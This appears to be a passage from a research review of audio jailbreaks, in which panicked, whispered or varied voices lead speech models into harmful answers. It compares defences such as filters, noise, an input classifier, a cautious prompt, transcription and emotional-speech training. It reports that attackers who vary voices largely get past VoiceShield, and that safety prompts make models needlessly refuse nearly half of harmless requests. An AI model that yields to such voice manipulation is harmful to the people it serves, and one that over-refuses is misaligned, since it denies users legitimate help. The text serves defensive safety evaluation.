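The low rates for Pro-Guard-Lite may be too optimistic, because it uses Llama Guard 3, which is also one of the three judges that scored the attacks. If the filter blocks everything Llama Guard flags, an answer that gets through needs both other judges to flag it to reach the required majority. Harmful answers that Llama Guard tends to miss would then be undercounted. Human labels on the answers that got past the filter would show how many harmful ones were missed.

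Qian and Li also tested attackers who adapted to the defence. The attack success rate rose from the low single digits to the low teens, still well below the rate without a defence. Adding noise, as TDNF does, could make other models less safe, as machine noise did with both SALMONN models in *Jailbreak-AudioBench*.

Even a 2% false refusal rate can produce far more needless refusals than prevented harmful answers, because harmless requests greatly outnumber harmful ones in ordinary use. Suppose one in 1,000 emotional requests is harmful, and attackers succeed as often as they did in this experiment. Out of 100,000 requests, Pro-Guard-Full would prevent about 43 harmful answers and refuse about 2,000 harmless requests, or about 46 for every harmful answer prevented. For TDNF, the figure would be about 270. Some of those refusals might happen even without a defence, but Qian and Li do not report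 how often the undefended model refused the same 500 recordings.

### An input guard and a warning prompt

In their survey of audio jailbreaks, Feng and colleagues tested two simpler defences on ten open audio models. One is VoiceShield, a classifier that screens the recording before it reaches the model, and the other is a cautious system prompt. They used 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests from JailbreakBench.

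| Defence | Plain harmful speech | Best of 20 varied voices | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1% | 45.8% | 17.1% |
| VoiceShield | 4.4% | 44.1% | 30.7% |
| Cautious prompt | 0.3% | 9.8% | 46.1% |

VoiceShield hardly reduced the success rate of attacks that varied the voice, and it nearly doubled needless refusals. It worked much better when attackers read a known text jailbreak aloud, cutting the success rate from 17.6% to 0.4%. Most of the varied recordings were not in English, so VoiceShield may have failed because it could not process the words, and the result cannot show whether emotion affects it.

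The cautious prompt worked against every attack in the study, but it also made the models refuse almost half of the harmless requests. Some of the improvement therefore probably came from a general reluctance to answer. *AOR-Bench* found the same problem with instructions that stress safety, which produced the highest refusal rates of the three kinds of prompt it tested, reaching 100% in some cases.

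Needless refusals were far more common here than in Qian and Li's pilot, even without a defence. JailbreakBench's harmless requests cover similar topics to its harmful ones, which makes them easy to refuse by mistake. But these requests were not emotional, so the test does not show how either defence treats a harmless caller who is crying or shouting.

### Transcribing first

A system could transcribe the speech and have a text model decide whether to refuse, so that the speaker's tone would not influence the decision. Qian and Li's results indirectly support this approach, because Qwen2-Audio gave far fewer harmful answers to typed requests than to panicked speech. However, the typed requests contained the exact words, so the comparison does not test transcription of fast, whispered or panicked speech.

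Transcription would also discard the information that VoxSafeBench tests. A model that receives only words cannot respond to a child's voice or slurred speech. It would do badly on *AOR-Bench* too, because the harmful and harmless recordings contain the same spoken words. A text model would refuse both kinds at about the same rate, t, and its balance score would be

2 × t × (1 − t) / (t + 1 − t) = 2t(1 − t)

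This is at most 50%, reached when the model refuses half of all requests. Nine of the 12 audio models scored higher. Adding a description of the background to the transcript, or letting the audio model make the final decision, would remove this limit.

A more promising arrangement would use the transcript to check for harmful requests and the original audio to decide how to answer permitted ones. A panicked voice could then change the tone and content of a reply without making the check more lenient. The check would still need a way to account for background sounds that make a request harmless.

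### Training on emotional speech

Developers could also include emotional voices in refusal training. If refusals weaken because panicked or whispered speech is unlike the training examples, adding such speech should help. Qian and Li recommend that both testing and safety training use the same words spoken in different ways. Feng and colleagues, who studied speaker emotion, leave such training to future work.

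The training methods described in the 2026 survey have other aims. One trains a model on recordings with deliberately harmful distortions, and another creates artificial activations that imitate harmful inputs, so that developers need less recorded speech. *ParaBridge* comes closer, because one version was trained only on emotional voices and responded better to emotion, but slightly worse to slurred speech, children's voices and children in the background. *ParaBridge* was meant to improve answers to harmless requests, not to strengthen refusals of harmful ones.

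A training set of harmful requests in frightened voices could teach a model to refuse anyone who sounds frightened. To prevent this, developers would need to include harmless requests in the same voices, paired with helpful answers. Testing should use speakers and vocal styles that were absent from training. If the model refused harmful requests in panicked and angry voices but still answered whispered ones, it would have learned to handle only particular sounds, and attackers could use others.
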